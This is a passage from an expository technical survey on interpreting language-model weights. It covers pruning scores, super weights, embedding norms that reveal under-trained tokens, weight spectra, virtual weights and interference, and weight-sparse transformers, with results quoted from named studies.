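On seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. The 65-billion-weight model lost only 0.3 points with Wanda. Wanda used 128 passages of text to measure the inputs, but LLaMA-7B still reached a perplexity of 7.66 with only one.

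The same study has a result that is useful to people who have only the weight file. Magnitude pruning normally compares all the weights in a layer. When Sun and colleagues compared each weight only with others applied to the same input, the pruned LLaMA-7B's perplexity improved from 17.29 to 8.86. Weights that share an input are multiplied by the same number, so their sizes are comparable. Most of the failure of magnitude pruning therefore came from comparing weights across different inputs. A list of the largest weights in a whole layer or model also compares weights across inputs.

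### A single weight that the model cannot do without

Pruning half of a model's weights tests how good a ranking of them is on average, so it can hide a serious mistake about a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in LLaMA-7B. Setting one particular weight to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and made it produce gibberish. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights raised perplexity only to 6.08.

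This "super weight" is unusually large, but some of the 7,000 weights whose removal did so little damage are larger. A list sorted by size would therefore put it near the top, below weights that matter far less, with nothing to distinguish it from them.

The super weight matters so much because its input is exceptionally large at one position in the text. The weight is in the third layer, in the matrix that carries the outputs of the feed-forward neurons back to the residual stream, where it connects neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968. It turns the neuron's large value into an enormous one in the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the enormous value persists through the rest of the model, at the same size whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight shrinks that value by 75%.

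Yu and colleagues then deleted the weight but put the enormous value back by hand. Deleting the weight alone had cut average accuracy from 70% to 35%, and restoring the value raised it only to about 50%, so the super weight also acts through other positions in the text. Deleting it makes the model favor common function words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

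One can find super weights by running the model once and looking for a spike in both the input and the output of these matrices. The norm of a matrix, which measures its overall size, does not help to find them. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) notes that super weights account for a negligible share of it. A common way to compress a matrix is to keep only the directions in which it stretches its inputs most. In the Llama-2 7B matrix that contains a super weight, this method has to keep at least 1,500 of the 4,096 directions to restore that weight.

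Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, looked for critical weights by size alone and found none in five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Zeroing the two largest weights of this type in each model changed perplexity by less than 0.2%. When they zeroed the two super weights already known in OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, perplexity rose from 13 to nearly 48,000. Yet the largest weights in the Qwen model were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

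Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the super weight phenomenon may not extend to all modern models. Their test is inconclusive because they searched these five models only by weight size and didn't look for spikes. It does show that a model's largest weight can be dispensable.

One weight matters so much partly because of the coordinates in which the developer published the model. Rotating the residual stream would spread the same connection over thousands of small weights, and deleting any one of them would have little effect.

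### Order, spread and sensitivity

If a weight's exact size is a poor guide to its importance, some other property must matter more. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, grouped the weights in each matrix into clusters of similar values and replaced each weight with its cluster's average. This left a few dozen distinct values in each matrix, but the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 8.64 to 9.08.

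They then replaced the 32 shared values in one feed-forward matrix with random numbers. Perplexity rose from 9.08 to 9.17 when they assigned the numbers in the same order as the original values, with the lowest number going to the lowest cluster, and to 9.76 when they assigned them in no particular order. Randomly rearranging all the entries of the matrix, which destroys whatever pattern it had learned, raised perplexity to 9.82. The ordered replacement therefore increased perplexity about an eighth as much as scrambling the whole matrix, while the unordered one increased it nearly as much as scrambling did.

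"Order" here runs from the most negative weight to the most positive, unlike a ranking by absolute size, which puts weights near zero last. Shifting all 32 values by the same amount, which changed the sign of some but kept their order, gave a perplexity of 9.13. This suggests that the pattern of higher and lower values across a matrix matters much more than the exact values. It doesn't help interpret the weights at the top of a list ranked by magnitude.

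Preserving the order of the weights is not enough to preserve the model's performance. Aizpurua and colleagues replaced each shared value with the square root of its size, keeping the sign. This kept the order exactly but made the variance of the weights 55 times larger, and perplexity rose to 1,160. Rescaling the new values to the original mean and variance brought it back to 9.09. The effect of a change also depends on which layer the matrix is in. The shift that was harmless in layer 10 raised perplexity to 117 in layer 1.

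The evidence for order is weaker than the headline comparison suggests, because the ordered random numbers also stayed much closer to the original weights than the unordered ones did. The researchers tried to separate the effect of order from that of distance with a regression over 28 changes. In the Llama model, order still predicted the damage after they accounted for distance, mean and variance, with a partial correlation of −0.56. In SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, the partial correlation was only −0.06.

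*Weight-Adjusted Gradients* combines size with sensitivity. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient. Increasing a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ changes the error by approximately

$$\delta L \approx \varepsilon\,w\,g$$

The score multiplies a weight by its gradient, so it measures how sensitive the model is to a percentage change in the weight. Optimal Brain Damage drops this first-order term because gradients are zero at a minimum of the error, but a trained language model is rarely at the minimum for any particular set of texts. Rescaling a neuron changes the weight and the gradient but leaves their product the same.

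Datta and colleagues used this score to choose about 1,500 of the roughly 3 billion weights in LLaMA3.2-3B. When they set those weights to zero, the model's results on most of their tests fell to nearly zero. Zeroing an equally small number of weights chosen by value or gradient alone did less damage. The formula holds only for small changes, and deleting a weight changes it by 100%, so the evidence for using the formula this way comes from the experiments, not the mathematics.

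They also tested the score on compression. They stored 5% or 10% of the groups of weights at full precision and rounded the rest to 4 bits, then gave the model programming problems. Choosing the protected groups by size gave LLaMA3.2-3B an average of 29.7%, hardly better than the 29.2% from choosing at random. The weight-gradient product gave 35.2%, and Optimal Brain Surgeon's score gave 34.8%. The choice made little difference on Gemma3-12B, a larger model from Google, where all four methods were within a point of each other.

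### Importance is not meaning

None of these scores shows what a weight is for. The super weight in LLaMA-7B is probably the most important number in that model, but deleting it damages every task, so the damage cannot link it to a particular fact, word or skill. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on every passage, so those weights cannot be specific to what any one passage is about.

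In one example, Datta and colleagues deleted 8,000 weights from Qwen3-4B and asked it how Greg and his three younger siblings should share $20. The model repeated the name "Greg" over and over. It had lost the ability to write a sentence, so a low score on mathematics problems would not show that the deleted weights stored arithmetic. As with an attention head, deleting weights is evidence that they serve a specific function only if the model loses that function and keeps others.

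A weight's importance is also a poor guide to whether training it will improve the model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights ranked most important in OLMo-1B. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran that comparison only once.

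### When size is a trace of training

A weight's size is more informative when we know what process produced it. In the digit-recognition network studied by Han and colleagues, the first-layer weights that survived pruning mostly connect to pixels near the centre of the image. The digits are in the centre, so pixels at the edges are almost always blank, with a value of zero. A weight whose input is zero receives no gradient, because changing it would not change the output, but weight decay still shrinks it. The small weights therefore show which pixels were blank in the training images.

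This inference works because each input has a known meaning and training affects unused weights in a known way. Both conditions also hold for a language model's embedding matrix, where each row belongs to one token.

### Tokens that the model hardly ever saw

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training the model, and often from different text. Some tokens in the vocabulary therefore hardly ever appear in training. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in the vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. When people asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, the models often answered with an unrelated word.

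Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find such tokens from the weights. A row of the embedding receives a gradient only when its token appears in the text. If the token never appears, weight decay is the only thing that changes the row. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so after $T$ steps its norm is

$$\lVert e_T\rVert = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\lVert e_0\rVert \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\,\lVert e_0\rVert$$

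With an average learning rate of 0.00015, a weight decay of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, the exponent is −7.5, and the row ends at about 0.06% of its original length. If a token appears regularly, its gradients keep counteracting the decay. An exceptionally short row therefore suggests that its token rarely or never appeared in training.

Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Every token's row in that matrix receives a gradient at every training step, even if the token isn't in the text. If the model's final vector is $h$ and it gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the gradient for that token's row is $p_i h$ when the correct next token is a different one. Training therefore pushes the rows of all unseen tokens away from the same vectors, so those rows end up close together. For these models, Land and Bartolo measured how close each row was to the rows of tokens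 they knew were unused.

Besides examining the weights, they prompted each model to repeat the suspicious tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% probability. This check takes little compute and doesn't depend on the norms. It also works when a developer exempts the embedding from weight decay. In that case, an unused row keeps its random starting values, so its norm may not be unusually small.

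Rotations of the residual stream make individual weights arbitrary, but they preserve the length of every row, so they do not affect this method. Multiplying everything that writes to the stream by the same constant would change all the lengths by the same factor. Token norms can therefore be compared within a model, but comparing a token's norm between two models means little without a common scale.

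In 2025, Lennart Finke's *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* applied the same idea to gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released that August. It described a separate group of about 900 tokens with very small norms, mostly reserved tokens with no assigned use, plus a few bytes that never occur in valid text. These tokens should not occur in training, so weight decay would make their norms small.

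The largest norms are harder to explain. Many belonged to English words common in code and step-by-step reasoning, which Finke connected to the last stages of training. Among tokens in other scripts, some of the largest norms belonged to Chinese phrases from spam for pornography and gambling sites. That these phrases are in the vocabulary shows only that they were in the text used to build it. Finke took their large norms as a sign that they were in the model's training data too. He also found that other OpenAI models could often explain what the phrases meant.

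This second piece of evidence matters because no simple formula predicts the length of a frequently trained row, which depends on how often the token appears, how varied its contexts are and how late in training it appears. A very small norm has one likely cause, which a prompt can confirm, but several training histories could have produced a very large norm, so a large norm is a reason to look at the token more closely.

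### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Some researchers have tried to judge how well a whole layer is trained by looking at the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, instead of at individual weights. These eigenvalues are the squares of the factors by which $W$ stretches vectors in its main directions, and the full set of them is called the spectrum. For a large matrix of independent random numbers, the spectrum fills a band with sharp edges. Training introduces correlations between the entries, which push some eigenvalues far beyond the band.

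Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data*, fitted a power law to the upper end of the spectrum,

$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

where $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues of size $\lambda$. A small $\alpha$ means that very large eigenvalues are relatively common. In well-trained networks, $\alpha$ is usually between about 2 and 6, and values above this range suggest that training has put little structure into the layer.

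A study of hundreds of published models found that simple norms tracked reported accuracy quite well among well-trained models of the same design, but often failed to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones. OpenAI's first GPT model was trained on much less data than GPT-2, yet it had smaller norms, which the usual theory associates with better models. The exponent $\alpha$, which describes the shape of the spectrum rather than its overall size, was more informative. GPT had more layers with unusually high values of $\alpha$, which correctly indicated that it was the worse model.

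Later tests gave more mixed results. In *Post-mortem on a Deep Learning Contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney studied models that contest organisers had trained with many different settings. Measures of shape worked well among models of the same depth but could fail across depths. Measures of scale worked well overall but poorly among models of the same depth. The correlation between a spectral measure and quality therefore depends on which models are compared.

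In 2026, Datta and colleagues compared seven ways of distributing a fixed number of small trainable modules among a model's layers. AlphaLoRA, which uses spectra to decide how many modules each layer needs, had the lowest average accuracy of the seven on both models. On LLaMA3.2-3B it scored 59.6%, compared with 60.0% for giving every layer the same number, a difference well within the margin of error. On Gemma3-12B it scored 81.5%, compared with 83.3%. These results give no reason to trust spectra for deciding which layers need more capacity, though they don't test whether spectra indicate training quality.

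Spectra also have a weakness that embedding norms do not. Inserting a suitable matrix and its inverse between a head's query and key matrices can make all the eigenvalues of the query matrix equal without changing the model's outputs. The query matrix's spectrum is therefore not determined by what the head computes. At best it reflects how training went, and only if nobody has changed the weights since. Its connection to training is also less well explained than that of embedding norms. Weight decay shrinks an unused embedding row by simple arithmetic, whereas the link between power laws and good training rests partly on analogies with statistical physics and partly on the correlations themselves.

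### Large neurons that adjust the model's confidence

Weight decay can also make a large norm informative. It penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps unusually large ones should be reducing the error enough to offset the penalty. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied last-layer neurons that seem to be exceptions. These neurons' outgoing weights have large norms, but multiplying those weights by the unembedding shows almost no direct effect on the choice between tokens.

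These neurons write in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. They still affect the output, because the model normalises the residual stream before computing the logits. Suppose the rest of the stream is a vector $r$, and the neuron adds a vector of length $c$ at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding $W_U$ ignores completely. With RMSNorm and its gains folded in, the logits are

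$$\text{logits} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + c^2}}\; r\,W_U$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The neuron's own vector has disappeared from the product, but its length remains in the denominator. If $r$ has length 3 and $c$ is 4, the denominator grows from 3 to 5, and every logit shrinks to 60% of its previous value. With two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 5, the favourite has a probability of 99.3%. The neuron reduces the difference to 3 and the probability to 95.3%. The model still prefers the same token but is less confident.

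The large norm fits this mechanism because the neuron can only change the denominator noticeably if $c$ is large compared with $r$. Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by ablating the neurons, both with the normalisation responding as usual and with the denominator fixed at its value in the intact model. Fixing the denominator removed most of the ablation's effect. They found such neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion weights.

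They also found neurons that adjust confidence in another way. These raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall word frequencies in the training text. Their norms alone would not distinguish them from the neurons that work through the normalisation. Telling the two apart requires following the weights into the unembedding and then checking the result by ablation.

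## Multiplying weight matrices to see what they connect

The individual entries of a head's matrices are arbitrary, but multiplying all the matrices along a path from one token to another cancels the arbitrary choices. The result is a table in which each row and each column corresponds to a token.

The shortest path runs from the embedding $W_E$ to the unembedding $W_U$, skipping every layer. In the product $W_E W_U$, the entry in the row for "Barack" and the column for "Obama" is the amount that "Barack" directly adds to the logit of "Obama". Elhage and colleagues found that this product tends to hold pairs like this one, which general grammar rules would not predict. They use the term "virtual weight" for the direct effect of one part of a model on another, obtained by multiplying the matrices between them.

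### Two tables for each attention head

A head has two such products, one for where it attends and one for what it copies:

$$M_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top, \qquad M_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

An entry of $M_{QK}$ shows how strongly the current token (the row) attends to an earlier token (the column). An entry of $M_{OV}$ shows how much full attention to one token (the row) adds to the logit of another (the column).

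Elhage and colleagues computed these tables for one-layer models that had attention heads but no feed-forward layer. Together, the two tables link an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. In one case the three were "Israel", "K" and "nes", and the last two begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of "in mind" and "at bay" when "keep" occurs earlier in the text. It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also raises the probability of "in bay" and "at mind". Errors like this were common, so a large entry can describe a real effect that is only a by-product of a useful one.

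Only differences within a row of $M_{QK}$ matter, so entries in different rows are not comparable. The tables are not a list of fixed three-token rules, because the other tokens in a text compete for attention. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so people need to summarise them.

### Copying heads

When a copying head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues looked for such heads using the eigenvalues of $M_{OV}$. An eigenvector of this table is a combination of tokens that the table only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens, such as plural words, raises the logits of the same group. For a head with 64 value coordinates, the nonzero eigenvalues match those of the 64-by-64 matrix $W_O W_U W_E W_V$, so one can find them without building the full table.

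A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had predominantly positive eigenvalues, and inspecting their tables by hand also suggested that they copy. The test can still mislead, as a table for two tokens shows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is 3 here. Positive eigenvalues therefore show that a head copies on average, but not that it copies every token.

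### How two heads form an induction head

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each word a single token, the induction head raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

1. At "Lovelace", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds a vector derived from "Ada" to the residual stream.
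2. At the second "Ada", a second-layer head computes a query from "Ada". Its key matrix picks up the vector that the first head added at "Lovelace", so the query and key match there.
3. The second-layer head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Lovelace" as the next token.

The matching in step 2 also has a table. With superscripts for the two layers, it is

$$W_E W_Q^{(2)}\left(W_E W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)} W_K^{(2)}\right)^\top$$

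A large diagonal entry means that a token attends strongly to positions that follow an earlier copy of it. If the explanation is right, both this table and the second head's $M_{OV}$ should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues found that every induction head in their two-layer model met both conditions. When they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which could not be predicted from the statistics of ordinary language, the heads still attended to the right positions.

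"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" looks for heads that work together by multiplying the matrices of each pair and comparing the norm of the product with the norms of its factors. Because of a software error, the original chart showed the second-layer heads reading from only one first-layer head. The corrected chart shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to several preceding tokens. The paper's basic explanation of induction heads still holds, but the heads interact more than the original chart suggested.

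### Projecting weights into the vocabulary

Larger models have feed-forward layers, whose neurons do not correspond to individual tokens. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed expressing all of a model's weights in terms of tokens. A neuron's outgoing weights form a vector in the residual stream, so multiplying them by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token the neuron might promote. Multiplying its incoming weights by the embedding matrix gives a score for every token it might respond to.

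They applied this mainly to GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They printed the top 50 token pairs from a few hand-picked heads and found heads concerned with geography, gender or parts of words. This shows that some heads are readable, but not how many. In about 5% of feed-forward neurons, the top 100 tokens for the incoming weights and the top 100 for the outgoing weights overlapped by at least 15%. The other neurons may still be readable, since a neuron can respond to one topic and promote another.

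As a check, Dar and colleagues ran the model on 60 film reviews. They compared the top tokens of each layer's output with the top tokens of the weights most active in that layer. The overlap was larger than with randomly chosen outputs. This supports the translation but does not show that any particular reading is correct.

They also compared two BERT models trained from different random starting points. When they correlated the models' weights after projecting them into the vocabulary, each layer of one model tended to match the same layer of the other. Without the projection, the matches looked random. We would expect this if each model arranges its residual stream in its own arbitrary way and the vocabulary provides a common reference.

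### Naming what a head does

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) used the value-output table to search whole models instead of selected heads. The search used word pairs for 20 relations, such as countries with their capitals. A head counted as implementing a relation if the right answer was among its top-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the pairs. The cutoff was the top 10 tokens for most relations and models, and the top 25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies.

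The 15% threshold sounds low, so they tried the same test on random matrices with a similar spread of values. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the trained model's 1,200 heads.

When the researchers removed 38 heads that scored on the country-capital relation, GPT-2 xl's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 88% to zero. Removing 38 other heads at random left it at 86%, and accuracy on a control task hardly changed. The results for other relations were less specific. Removing 99 heads that link things to their categories, such as "tiger" to "animal", cut accuracy on that task from 71% to 32%, but it also cut accuracy on a control task from 71% to 41%.

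A search for known relations misses any that nobody thought to list, so Elhelo and Geva also inferred relations from the weights. For each head, they chose the 30 tokens whose vectors it lengthened most in proportion to their original length, listed the five top outputs for each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the pattern. Taking the largest entries of the table instead would have favoured tokens with long embedding vectors, and in GPT-2 xl the two selections barely overlapped. One head they examined in Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, mapped weeks to months, months to years and years to decades.

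GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads. GPT-4o had correctly judged whether a pattern existed for 80% of them, and in 87% of its errors it had described a pattern that the students could not see. If the sample is representative, GPT-4o described a nonexistent pattern for about 17% of all heads and missed a real one for about 3%. The share of heads with a visible pattern would then be closer to 47% than 62%.

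The value-output table also shows only what a head would write if it attended to a given token, not which prompts would lead it to write that. According to its weights, head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small copies 88% of the names tested. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted the name only 23% of the time. When the prompt contained examples of names mapped to themselves, it did so 92% of the time.

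### Checking each connection by running the model

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that adds a check to every reading. It works on features from a transcoder, a separate network that approximates a feed-forward layer using many more units, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each unit stands for one thing.

WeightLens multiplies each feature's incoming weights by the embedding and keeps only tokens that score at least four standard deviations above the average. It also finds features in earlier layers that connect strongly to the feature, and adds the tokens that describe them. It then runs the model on each token alone and discards any that fail to activate the feature.

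At least one token survived for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model as judge to compare the resulting descriptions with ones based on texts that activate each feature. Text written to match the WeightLens descriptions generally activated the features at least as reliably as text written to match the others. But the WeightLens descriptions missed more of the other things that activate the features, especially those that depend on context.

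The check matters because the raw products can be very misleading. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to the word "all". The tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. It also has a very strong connection from a layer 18 feature that responds to "all", which explains its behaviour.

The check can also reject a sensible connection. A feature in layer 3 responds to Python code for drawing charts, and its weights connect it to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer 3 feature on its own, so WeightLens discards both.

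### Connections that nobody trained

Superposition can produce connections like the one from "Penh". Suppose one layer writes three features into a residual stream with only two coordinates, using directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

A later layer has one unit for each feature, which reads along that feature's direction. The virtual weights are the dot products of the directions:

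| | Unit for A | Unit for B | Unit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The training task required only the three 1s. The six entries of −0.5 arise because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. Someone reading the table would therefore be wrong to conclude that A inhibits B and C.

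If A occurs alone, the units for B and C each receive −0.5, and a ReLU unit outputs zero, as it would for an input of zero. If A and B occur together, each of their units receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should. Interference can also be positive. A unit that A should suppress reads along the direction opposite to A, so B and C each excite it by 0.5.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights a central issue in explaining a model as a whole. They studied attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one example at a time, mainly to avoid these weights.

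### A transformer with all its connections written out

Until 2026, the evidence for interference weights came mostly from toy networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures them in the one-layer transformer that completed "ACETYLCHOLINE". That model has no normalisation or biases, so multiplying its matrices gives exact results, without the approximations larger models require.

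Turner and colleagues replaced the 1,024 neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, and kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction. They then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions in the text, features and logits. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position directly to logit | 21.0 |
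| Token or position directly to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Query to key, in four heads | 104.9 |
| Token or position through a head to logit | 83.9 |
| Token or position through a head to feature | 83.9 |

All of them pass through a residual stream with 256 coordinates, so the model could not have set each one independently.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the formula is

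$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the unit that the weight starts from, $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. The formula descends from Optimal Brain Damage. It shows why a large weight can be ineffective. When its source is active with $s = 1$, a weight of 5 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000125. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 10% scores 0.045, which is 3,600 times as much.

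A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. For weights that lead to a logit,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - p_j\left(1 - e^{-sw}\right)\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if token $j$ is the correct next token $t$, and 0 otherwise. A negative value means that the model does better without the weight.

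Of the virtual weights from "IN" to the logits, the largest is to "utions". ("Mrs" ranked first for the embedding in the ACETYLCHOLINE example because that ranking added the effects of token and position.) "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so the last term of the formula is always zero. Because the weight is positive, the logarithm is negative whenever "IN" occurs, so this weight makes the prediction worse every time it has any effect.

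The harm is small because other parts of the model push "utions" down, making the weight about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell in the ranking, "T" came first, and "E", the correct continuation in ACETYLCHOLINE, came second. This path runs directly from token to logit without involving the transcoder, so badly chosen features cannot explain the result.

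### Useful and harmful weights of every size

Some large virtual weights are informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress fragments of European words. Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Those weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the ranking, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones near the top.

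Reading a single path can mislead, as a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code shows. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but the same positions also affect it through the attention heads, and the two effects nearly cancel, so position has little net effect. The weight from the line-break token is small and easy to overlook, while other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. Attention to surrounding code excites the feature at both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights stop it from activating at the other whitespace.

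To see how common such cases are, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes. Effectiveness separated them better than size did, though the two kinds were still mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one.

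Sorting connections by effectiveness would be a poor way to look for backdoors, because effectiveness is an average over text. A connection that matters only after a rare trigger phrase would score close to zero and look like interference.

### Most virtual weights are removable, but too many remain

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss on unseen text by only 0.01 nats, about a 1% rise in perplexity, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Choosing which weights to remove by their size did much more damage at every level of removal. But when Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed far worse.

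They also asked how many weights could be removed while keeping every helpful one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the values were so close to zero that their sign is uncertain, so the true share of helpful weights may be lower. Counting only the clear cases still left tens of percent, or tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

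The results are more encouraging when measured by total benefit. The most helpful 2.4% of weights provide an estimated 90% of it, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. But 2.4% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. These figures come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

It is uncertain how well the proportions carry over to larger models. Turner and colleagues stopped training while the loss was still falling, and longer training might have changed the amount of interference. Measuring helpfulness throughout a large model takes too much computation. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, but did not test whether those weights were interference.

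Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make the network much sparser, and suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. If the model has learned that a token ending one word tends to precede a token beginning another, a token-to-token table needs a huge number of entries to represent that rule. A table with units for "ends a word" and "begins a word" might need only one entry.

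## Finding better units than the single weight

Some researchers look for better units by training new models whose weights are readable. Others split an ordinary model's weights into new pieces. In late 2026 a third group argued that neither is necessary, because the neurons of modern models are mostly readable already.

### Training a model with almost no weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still received gradients, so a weight could become nonzero again if its next update was large enough. A weight's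 size is a poor guide to whether a finished model needs it, but these models could adapt to each deletion during the rest of training.

With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many coordinates uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes ruling out interference weights as the method's big advantage. The zero weights also remove most of the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because almost any rotation would make many of them nonzero. A sparse model therefore has preferred coordinates, so it makes sense to ask what each one represents.

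Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave an on-off switch to every neuron, every coordinate inside a head, and every point where a layer reads or writes a coordinate of the residual stream. A unit that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches to solve the task with as few units as possible. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The target was a loss of 0.15, which a model gets if it always gives the right answer a probability of 86%.

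At the same loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. A dense model has ordinary, mostly nonzero weights. Switching off only the circuit in the sparse model severely harmed performance on the task.

### Closing a string with nine connections

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections, few enough to follow completely:

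1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron gives a positive output at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive output at a double mark and a negative output at a single one.
2. A head in a later layer computes its key from the first neuron. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head computes its value from the second neuron. It therefore copies a positive number if the string began with a double mark and a negative number if it began with a single one, and the sign decides which closing mark the model predicts.

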